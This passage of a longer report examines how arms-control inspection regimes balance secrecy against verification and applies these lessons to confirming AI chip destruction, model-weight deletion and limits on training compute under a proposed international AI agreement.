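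The Annex lets a state point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The Convention goes into more detail for challenge inspections, which one member can request at short notice when it suspects another of a violation. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn the full recipe of a commercial product. In exceptional cases it may let only certain inspectors into part of a site.

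The host may also limit how many buildings the inspectors can enter, but let them choose which ones. Choosing at random is more likely to catch a large operation than a small one. If inspectors enter five of a site's 20 buildings, they have a 25% chance of finding an illegal laboratory that occupies one building. If the operation occupies four buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them is about 72%.

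In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own military sites before the treaty was complete, but no state requested a real challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The rehearsals helped work out procedures, but the hosts were not trying to hide chemical weapons.

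#### Confidential business information in American law

The United States put the Convention into domestic law with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act bars inspectors from examining a company's financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the Convention requires it. It also exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who wilfully discloses such information without authority can go to prison for up to five years. Because the OPCW is exempt from liability, the Act allows companies to sue the US government for harm that the inspectors cause.

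None of this protects a company from legal use of the information it discloses. The Act requires the government to share the information with other federal agencies to enforce this law "or any other law", and to provide it in proceedings where it is relevant. In those proceedings, the information stays confidential only as far as this does not impair the case. An environmental regulator could use a company's declaration to help fine the company, though competitors still could not read the declaration. Congress had little need to offer companies more protection, because it had made reporting compulsory.

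The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that he believes may threaten national security, an exception the Convention does not make. If other members claimed the same power, it would be most useful to a member that was hiding something.

### The IAEA's duties to keep secrets and to report

The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, subject to their responsibilities to the agency. Those responsibilities include reporting non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must inform all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly if it finds that a state has broken its obligations.

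The standard inspection agreement reconciles secrecy with reporting by restricting who receives the details. The agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It may publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the state agrees. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests similar confidentiality for inventories of AI hardware.

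On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Israel had prepared the attack long before, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it. Iranian officials nevertheless accused the agency of helping to make the attack possible, and by early July Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

The Board has treated states that come forward more mildly. Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. The Board found it in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council for information only, and commended its cooperation. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. This leniency resembles the reduced fines for companies that report their own pollution,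 but it depends on a vote among governments, so a state with fewer allies on the Board would have less reason to expect it.

The IAEA has also tried managed access with a reluctant host. It suspected that Iran had carried out explosives tests related to nuclear weapons at Parchin, a military site. In September 2015 Iranian staff took dust samples there while the agency monitored them, under an arrangement whose terms stayed confidential. The agency considered the samples authentic, though critics thought inspectors should have taken them themselves. Delay harmed verification more than the sampling method did. The agency had been asking for access since early 2012, and Iran had altered the site extensively in the meantime. The agency said these changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

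Secrecy can also shield the inspectorate from criticism. In 2015 McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, found that researchers could not see the records of the agency's safeguards department, however old they were. The Board had decided in 1996 to release most of its papers after two years, but it never published that decision and released very few papers. Researchers found some of the Board's papers in American and British archives instead. One critic recalled seeing an unpublished report on how often the surveillance cameras in one country were out of order. Publishing such a report might help a state cheat, but outsiders need such information to judge how far to trust a finding of "no indication".

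### South Africa's destroyed weapons

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons, each containing roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Workers dismantled the weapons, melted down the uranium and shredded the design documents. After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, South Africa declared its uranium to the IAEA without saying what it had been for. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 1993.

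By then inspectors had spent more than a year checking whether the declaration was complete. They could weigh the uranium that South Africa showed them, but they had to work out from factory records how much it had produced. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a product that is rich in the isotope uranium-235, which a bomb needs, and waste that contains less of it. No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so

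F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W,

where F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and each x is the fraction of that mass that is uranium-235.

In a hypothetical case, a plant processed 100,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and left 99,500 kg of waste measured at 0.45%. The feed contained 711 kg of uranium-235 and the waste 448 kg, so inspectors should find 263 kg in the product. If the waste was really at 0.40%, they should find 313 kg. An error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the waste therefore changes the expected amount by 50 kg, about as much uranium-235 as one South African bomb contained.

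The inspectors' calculations for South Africa also showed an apparent discrepancy at first. After studying the plant's daily operating records and questioning its staff, they concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what it could have produced. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. After de Klerk's speech, they visited the weapons facilities, examined the surviving records of the dismantling, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

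South Africa destroyed its weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which kept their design from the inspectors and meant that it had not violated the treaty. It therefore needed no protection from the consequences of a breach. The check worked because South Africa had kept its production records when it shredded the designs, and because its government wanted outsiders to believe it and let them go wherever they asked. A less willing state could have destroyed the production records too, leaving inspectors no way to tell how much uranium was missing.

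### UNSCOM and the use of inspections for spying

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify most of this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM borrowed inspectors, equipment and intelligence from governments. It had good reason to, because Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years. Much of the truth came out only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

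Some of those governments were also trying to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

The sites inspectors most needed to see were also those where a visit put Saddam in most danger. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, so questioning its staff could reveal how to get past his guards. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the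 obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff lent by governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in exchange.

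Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted intrusive inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that the United States would then have had no need to invade in 2003. This is probably too simple. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so a clean report might not have satisfied Washington. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to keep inspectors at a distance. But the spying did give Iraq a real security reason to obstruct them, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was protecting itself or hiding violations.

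### Checks that never reveal the secret

Secrecy rules apply once an inspector has learned a secret. An inspection can also be designed so that the inspector never learns it, much as the ban on testing IRA rifles prevented anyone from learning their history.

The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a simple method to detect breaches while keeping secrets. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It settled for access to a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles the factory also made.

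#### Information barriers

An information barrier is a sealed device that takes a secret measurement and displays only whether the item passes. The detector inside might record a warhead's full range of gamma rays, from which an expert could learn about its design. A computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria and turns on a green or red light.

Britain and Norway began working on such devices in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire them, so Norwegian inspectors could not examine a British warhead directly. For an exercise in 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. British inspectors followed the material through the process with seals, cameras and an information barrier. The countries swapped roles the next year for an exercise in managed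 access.

The host worries that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector worries that it shows green whatever it measures. The inspector cannot take the box apart after it has measured a real warhead, because it may still contain the secret. One remedy is to build ten identical boxes and let the inspector pick one for the measurement and dismantle the other nine. If the host had rigged one box, it would escape detection only if the inspector picked it for the measurement, a chance of one in ten.

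#### The zero-knowledge warhead test

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that an item awaiting dismantlement is identical to a reference warhead. The test has five steps.

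1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, perhaps because he picked it at random from missiles on duty.
2. Out of his sight, the host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors and loads each detector with a starting count. If a genuine warhead would let an average of t neutrons register at a given position, the host loads about N − t, where N is a total that both sides know.
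3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item.
4. The host sends the same beam of neutrons through each object from the same angle.
5. The inspector reads the totals. Behind a genuine warhead each detector shows about (N − t) + t = N, so the image is blank.

If N is 5,000 and t is 2,000 at one position, the starting count is about 3,000. A genuine item adds about 2,000, for a total of about 5,000. A fake with less metal there might let 2,300 neutrons register, for a total of 5,300. Random variation has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71, so this total is more than four standard deviations too high.

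If every starting count were exactly N − t, the size of the random variation could reveal t. The host therefore draws each starting count from a Poisson distribution, which describes such random counts, with mean N − t. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has a mean and variance of N whatever t is. An inspector who sees only the totals for a genuine warhead cannot work out its shape from them.

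The random choice in step 3 deters the host from preparing a special set of detectors to make a fake look blank. If the host does so, the inspector has a 50% chance of putting that set behind the real warhead, where it produces a visible pattern. Over five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32. A failed test may also reveal part of the warhead's design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

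Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Their equipment could detect when two arrangements differed. Researchers are trying to apply the same principle to the work AI chips do.

The test shows only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass. It also cannot show how many warheads a state has kept elsewhere, so an inspectorate would still need declarations, production records and access to sites.

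### Limits on circulation and bars on legal use

Most of these arrangements restrict who may see the information. None makes it inadmissible as evidence.

| Arrangement | Who may receive the information | Legal use against the party |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention and OPCW policy | Staff who need it, other member states and, by special decision, UN bodies | No bar |
| US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act | The OPCW, other member states, Congress and federal agencies, but generally not the public | Expressly allowed |
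| IAEA Statute and inspection agreements | Staff who need it and the Board, which must report non-compliance to the UN | No bar |
| UNSCOM | The Security Council, and in practice some governments' intelligence services | No bar |
| Information barriers and zero-knowledge tests | The inspector, who learns only whether the item passed | No bar, but only the result is available to use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its members to criminalize the activities it bans. A company in the United States files its declaration with the Commerce Department, and the government forwards the information to the OPCW. A government that can fine or prosecute the company therefore has the declaration before the OPCW's secrecy rules apply.

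## Confirming that chips and model weights have been destroyed

Inspectors can confirm the destruction of AI chips much as they confirm the destruction of rifles, by counting the chips, watching a machine shred them and examining the remains. The destruction of model weights is harder to confirm because copies of the file may survive elsewhere. A verification body therefore needs separate procedures for chips and weights, which expose the inspected party to different legal claims.

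### Registering and shredding chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would leave most existing chips in use under monitoring, but would also regulate how states dispose of them. Each state would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. States would have to give the treaty body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and get its approval. The body could send inspectors to watch the transfer and require records of who had custody of the chips on the way.

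No state could destroy chips without oversight. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the verification body had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell their parts without permission. Without certification, a company that had 100,000 chips and reported that 2% failed each year could remove 2,000 a year from the register without proving they had been destroyed.

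The draft leaves the method of destruction to an annex that nobody has written yet, but choosing a method is probably the easiest part. An H100's processor has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres of silicon, and no workshop could reassemble it after shredding. The inspectors' main difficulty is confirming that the object being shredded is the chip on the register.

A recent smuggling case shows how a party might deceive inspectors. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers containing restricted AI chips to China. The defendants allegedly put thousands of dummy servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse where the real ones were supposed to be (Fortune, 2026). Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers to the dummies. He was preparing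 for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun has since pleaded guilty to four charges, including obstruction of justice (ServerNews, *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, 2026).

An inspector who checks only labels could certify the destruction of empty metal boxes. A better check is to switch a chip on, read the identity stored in its circuits and have it run a demanding calculation that a cheaper chip could not finish in time. The inspector then keeps the chip in sight until it reaches the shredder, as the IICD planned to do with guns. Chips that no longer work cannot be tested this way, so inspectors would have to open some of them or use X-rays.

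### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to test every chip to find out whether a register is accurate. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing or fake, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. A random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 checks would work nearly as well for a million chips with 1% missing.

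But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 chips, which is enough to do a lot of computing. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and they calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach that total in about 12 days. It makes more sense to choose the number of missing chips that would be dangerous, m, and work backwards. For a stock of N chips, the chance of finding a gap is roughly 1 − (1 − n/N)^m, which gives these sample sizes for N = 100,000:

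| Missing chips | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 12 days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 4 months |
| 17 | 16,200 | nearly 2 years |

The body may not need a 95% chance of detection. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* aims only to deter a party that wants to cheat undetected. If the party would gain 50 from cheating but lose 100 if exposed, a 60% chance of detection is enough. When 1% of the chips are missing, 92 checks provide that chance.

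Honest mistakes can look like violations. If clerks have entered one serial number in a thousand wrongly, a check of 300 chips has a 26% chance of finding an error even if no chip is missing. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that a cheater could pass off violations as faults if inspectors were too forgiving. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

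### Chips that nobody declared

This arithmetic covers only chips on the register. If a company owns 120,000 chips and declares 100,000, inspectors can check every declared chip and find no discrepancy, because the sample is drawn from the register and cannot include the other 20,000.

To look for them, the body needs a count that does not come from the party. As with South Africa's uranium, it can compare what went in with what it can account for:

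unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips certified as destroyed − chips declared.

If a country has imported a million chips, exported 150,000, destroyed 50,000 under supervision and declared 780,000, it still has to account for 20,000. Scher and colleagues would take the import figure mainly from the sales records of chip manufacturers, distributors and server makers over the previous few years. Sales of the specialised memory that AI chips use would provide a cross-check, because other firms make that memory.

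The equation depends on an accurate import figure, but sales records don't include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, and 1,000 would be enough to perform a forbidden training run in 12 days. To narrow it, the draft relies on power consumption, satellite images, interviews and intelligence on the black market. These work well for big sites, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

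Matching serial numbers to sales records also creates a legal risk that the IRA did not face, because the 1997 Acts banned tests that would trace a weapon's history. A verification body has to do this kind of tracing to know whether it has seen all the chips. If the register shows that a chip found in Shanghai came from a server that Supermicro sold to a buyer in Southeast Asia, American prosecutors could use that record as a lead.

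A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could reduce this conflict. The manufacturer and the party each enter a list of serial numbers, and the calculation shows how many numbers are on both lists without showing which. The body might learn, for example, that 2,000 of the 100,000 declared chips do not match any legal sale to that country. Prosecutors would have no serial numbers to follow, though the count might be enough to start an investigation.

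### Why one deletion proves so little

When a computer deletes a file, it normally marks the space as free, and the data stays until new data overwrites it. Overwriting is unreliable on the flash memory in modern drives because the drive often writes new data to a fresh location and leaves the old data where it was. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable way to verify deletion is to read every physical block of the drive, but that the time and cost make this impractical. Inspectors can avoid the problem by shredding the drive.

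Other copies are a bigger problem, because even a company that sincerely wanted to delete them all might struggle to find them. During training, a developer regularly saves the current weights in case a machine fails, so one run produces many versions of the model. The finished version goes to every data centre that serves customers, perhaps including a cloud company's sites. Engineers also make compressed versions that cost less to run and adapted versions for particular tasks.

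A party acting in bad faith needs only one copy of the weights to keep a model. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Destroying every drive Meta owned would not have removed those copies.

### Proof of secure erasure

A verifier can establish that a machine holds no weights, even without trusting its owner or software. Because the machine's memory is limited, filling it with data the verifier has chosen leaves no room for anything else.

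*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the earliest software version to Perito and Tsudik in 2010. In its simplest form the protocol has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine as much random data as its memory can hold.
2. The machine writes the data over everything in its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the data back and compares it with the original.

The data has to be random because a machine could compress a regular pattern and keep old contents in the space it saved. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as successful if, at some moment, the verifier's data and the machine's memory are identical and the data is as large as the machine's writable memory. A machine that kept w bits of the old contents would have to discard w bits of the random data and guess them in step 3, with a 1 in 2^w chance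 of guessing them all correctly.

For large machines, it is quicker to request a random sample of the data. If the owner has secretly kept a fraction f of the memory for something else, the probability that k requests all miss that part is (1 − f)^k. On a machine with 20 terabytes of storage, 30 requests would detect two terabytes of hidden weights, a tenth of the total, about 96% of the time. Detecting one hidden gigabyte on the same machine with 95% probability would take about 60,000 requests.

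The machine could also falsely pass the check by fetching the missing data from another computer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this easily defeats most protocols, which assume that the machine is isolated. Their own protocols remain secure as long as the connection to that computer is relatively slow, because the verifier can reject late answers.

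#### A trial on AI hardware

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a trial of one of these designs. The verifier sends only a short random seed, and the machine calculates the filling itself. Each value L(n) in the filling comes from a hash function H, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k)),

where p₁ to p_k are earlier positions in the sequence. A machine that has discarded a value therefore has to recalculate many others to recover it. The server's processor managed 40.9 million hashes a second, so in the one millisecond allowed for an answer it could do about 40,900. The trial used a structure in which recovering a discarded value takes at least 65,536, which is too many.

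On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, an early version overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. From measurements on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping one unit of a newer Nvidia system would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Wiping 15 terabytes of disks as well could take over 24 hours, because the drives write slowly once their fast cache is full.

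The verifier has to wipe every connected machine at once, or the owner can move the weights from one to the next. The verifier also has to leave some memory unwiped to keep the operating system and drivers running. samdorey hopes to get this remainder below one gigabyte. If every unit in a data centre had a spare gigabyte, about 2,000 units could hold a two-terabyte weights file, and 500 could hold a version compressed to a quarter of the size. This is an upper limit on what an owner could hide there, because the working software occupies most of that space.

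A successful test proves only that the machine was empty at that moment, apart from the remainder. The owner could have copied the weights to a drive beforehand and can copy them back afterwards.

### Destroying the key instead of the file

If a company has only ever stored its weights in encrypted form, it can make them unreadable by destroying the encryption key. A typical 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values, too many for anyone to guess. Unlike erasure, this also works on copies that the company has forgotten or a thief has taken, if they are encrypted with the same key.

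The company has to show that no copy of the key survives, and a key is much easier to hide than the weights. It fits in any memory that an erasure test leaves unwiped, and an employee can write it on paper. Some companies keep keys in tamper-resistant devices that generate them internally and never release them. The inspector can watch such a device being destroyed, but has to trust that it worked as its manufacturer claims.

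The parties could also split the key. The company and the verification body would each hold a random string of bits, and both strings would be needed to produce the key. When the model is due to be destroyed, the body destroys its own string. It then knows that nobody can rebuild the key from the two strings, even if the company has kept its own. The company would depend on the body every time it started the model, which it might accept for an archive but probably not for a product.

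Neither arrangement covers weights that someone copied while they were unencrypted. Chips need unencrypted weights to compute, and *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory even with Nvidia's confidential-computing mode switched on. That mode restricts which programs can read the memory, so a person who got around the restrictions could copy the weights without the key. Destroying the key proves that the encrypted copies are useless, but the company still has to show that no other copies were made.

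### Logs and testimony about other copies

A storage log records who read or copied a file and when, so it can lead inspectors to backups and to the cloud companies that received the model. But the company writes its own log and may have left out entries. If the company regularly gives the verification body a hash of the log, the body can detect any later change, since even a small edit produces a different hash. The hash would not reveal copies that the company never logged.

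*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic without relying on the company's own account. Devices on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world would hash all the data that passes. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some and require the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A gateway would block hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data packets. The devices would have to be in place before training began, because two terabytes can leave over a 100-gigabit connection in under three minutes. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

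Even a perfect record covers only the sites that have the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure monitoring hardware for AI chips, acknowledges that its design has the same limitation.

Employees can tell inspectors about copies of model weights made before any monitoring existed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up but not certain to be effective, because much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 98% for a hidden data centre known to 200 people, but 4% for a drive in a safe known to two. Inspectors are therefore least likely to get testimony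 about small violations like the drive, for which they also have the least other evidence.

### Deletion orders in practice

Governments and courts have already ordered companies to delete models and data, and have mostly taken the companies' word that they complied. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about its use of face recognition, kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, and used faces from customers' photos to develop technology that it offered to other businesses. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with users' biometric data, and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

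In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The government accused the company of collecting data from children under 13 without properly notifying their parents or getting the parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, requiring the company to delete images and algorithms from its face-recognition system and to tell third parties to do the same.

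These orders cover derived models as well as the original data, which makes them a useful precedent for destroying compressed and adapted versions of an AI model. Their method of confirmation is weaker, because the FTC did not send inspectors to look for copies. It can demand documents and question staff if it suspects a false statement, but the threat of a perjury charge deters false statements only if they are likely to be discovered.

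Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica shows the risk of relying on a firm's own word that it has deleted data. In 2015 Facebook learned that the political consultancy had obtained data about millions of Facebook users, and demanded that the firm delete it. The firm certified that it had. In March 2018 The New York Times reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw data, although the firm maintained that it had deleted everything.

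A 2025 copyright settlement also relies on certification. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them within 30 days of the final judgment, and to certify the destruction. The agreement did not require it to destroy any models.

The settlement made an exception for files that Anthropic had a legal duty to preserve. Companies in litigation generally have to keep relevant evidence, and courts can extend that duty to things a company would normally delete. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's output because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it. A company that destroyed its weights under an AI agreement might also be destroying evidence that someone else was entitled to see. Under US federal law, destroying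 records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. A law on destruction would therefore have to settle whether the duty to destroy or the duty to preserve comes first, and protect the destruction of the weights as well as the information disclosed in the process.

### What each method exposes

The companies in these cases already faced legal claims, so confirming the deletion added little to their legal risk. A company that comes forward voluntarily takes a greater risk. The table shows what each method would require a company to reveal and who could use the information.

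| Method | What it proves | What the party reveals | Legal claims this could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers matched with sales records | Whether declared chips exist and match known sales | Suppliers, dates and locations | Export-control and customs prosecutions |
| Custody records and witnessed shredding | Destruction of particular chips | Sites, handlers and the loss of the chips | Claims by lenders who hold the chips as security |
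| Proof of secure erasure | That a machine was empty at one moment | The machine's existence and memory size | Penalties for an undeclared site |
| Key destruction | That copies encrypted with that key are unreadable, if no copy of the key survives | Where and when the company used the weights | Claims for destroying evidence |
| Storage logs and network records | Where recorded copies went | Customers, file names and training data | Copyright and privacy suits |
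| Staff testimony | What particular people knew or did | Their own part in any violation | Prosecution, or suits for breach of confidentiality |

Erasure tests reveal the least, because the verifier sees only the random data it asked for, and storage logs reveal the most. A log that lists the files in a training set could identify thousands of copyright owners with a possible claim. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that owners in the European Union can sue for damages, seek an injunction and, where appropriate, have infringing material seized. The Anthropic settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, but the judge had found that the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. A detailed list of the destroyed files could therefore interest people the settlement did not cover.

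Even admitting that a copy of the weights exists may have legal consequences, depending on the country. In November 2025 a Munich court held that an OpenAI model's weights contained reproductions of song lyrics the model had memorised. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

### Whether weights can be "permanently inaccessible or unusable"

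A shredded chip meets the definition of destruction in the British Act of 1997, and so do the weights on a shredded drive. A model as a whole meets it only if every copy does.

A body could come close to confirming that a model's weights had been destroyed if it had supervised the model since before training. The weights would have to stay encrypted in storage, with the body holding half of the key. Every cable out of the data centre would have to be monitored, and guards would have to control what people carried out. At the end, the body would destroy its half of the key and the inspectors would wipe or shred the machines. Much of this equipment exists only as a proposal or an early trial, and no company is known to have trained a leading model under such conditions. For a model trained without these controls, nobody can check afterwards what left the building, so inspectors could honestly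 report only that they had confirmed that the listed copies were destroyed and had found no sign of others.

Destroying the chips that could run surviving copies could still make those copies unusable, but finding the chips would take a very thorough search. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Seven H100s could therefore hold the model, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 without registering them.

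Developers have also published the weights of many models for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using these models. Their draft instead bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations. Inspectors would have to enforce this limit by monitoring the chips that stay in use.

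## Confirming that limits on AI computing are kept

A limit on AI computing typically caps the number of operations that go into training one model. To check it, a verification body has to establish how much computing a party did and what the computing was for. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. The run performs

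10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 operations.

The body needs separate evidence for each number. Inspectors can count the chips, and the manufacturer publishes their top speed, although many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Power records show roughly how long the chips were busy. The 40%, which engineers call utilisation, is harder to check because it depends on how well the company's software keeps the chips supplied with data. If the true figure were 50%, the run would have performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

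### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a correct total does not show how the chips were used, since they could have spent half the month serving customers. Under compute accounting, the operator keeps a registry of jobs, and enough of those jobs must be verified that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size needs

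10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours,

or just under 10% of the month's total. But a party can spread a run over several months, so the unverified hours accumulate:

| Share of chip-hours verified | Unverified chip-hours a month | Time to accumulate a run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720,000 | 1 month |
| 95% | 360,000 | 2 months |
| 99% | 72,000 | 10 months |
| 99.9% | 7,200 | 8 years |

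Unverified hours at different data centres also add up, because chips at several sites can work on one model. Scher and Thiergart would exempt sites that cannot support a large run, but they warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out such a run together, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres.

Baker and colleagues divide the possible evidence into six layers. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they think each could eventually verify compliance by itself.

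If three layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. The layers are not completely independent, though. Both kinds of external device would probably need a small computing cluster that rival parties trust to analyse the data, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both.

### Re-running part of the declared work

Verifiers can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and engineers call each saved version a checkpoint. The check could work as follows:

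1. During the run, the company gives the verification body a hash of each checkpoint, of the code and of the training data.
2. The body picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. The company loads the starting checkpoint, code and data for those intervals into a secure cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the training for each interval and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

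The company has to commit to its records before it knows which intervals the body will pick. If it had invented a tenth of its records, the body would catch it about 96% of the time by checking 30 random intervals, according to the sampling formula used for counting chips.

Shorter intervals between checkpoints reduce the computing needed for verification but increase the storage. With hourly checkpoints, repeating 30 intervals takes 300,000 chip-hours, which would occupy a secure cluster of 100 chips for four months. With a checkpoint every minute, the same cluster needs only 50 hours, but the company has to store 43,200 checkpoints for the month, or about 86,000 terabytes at two terabytes each.

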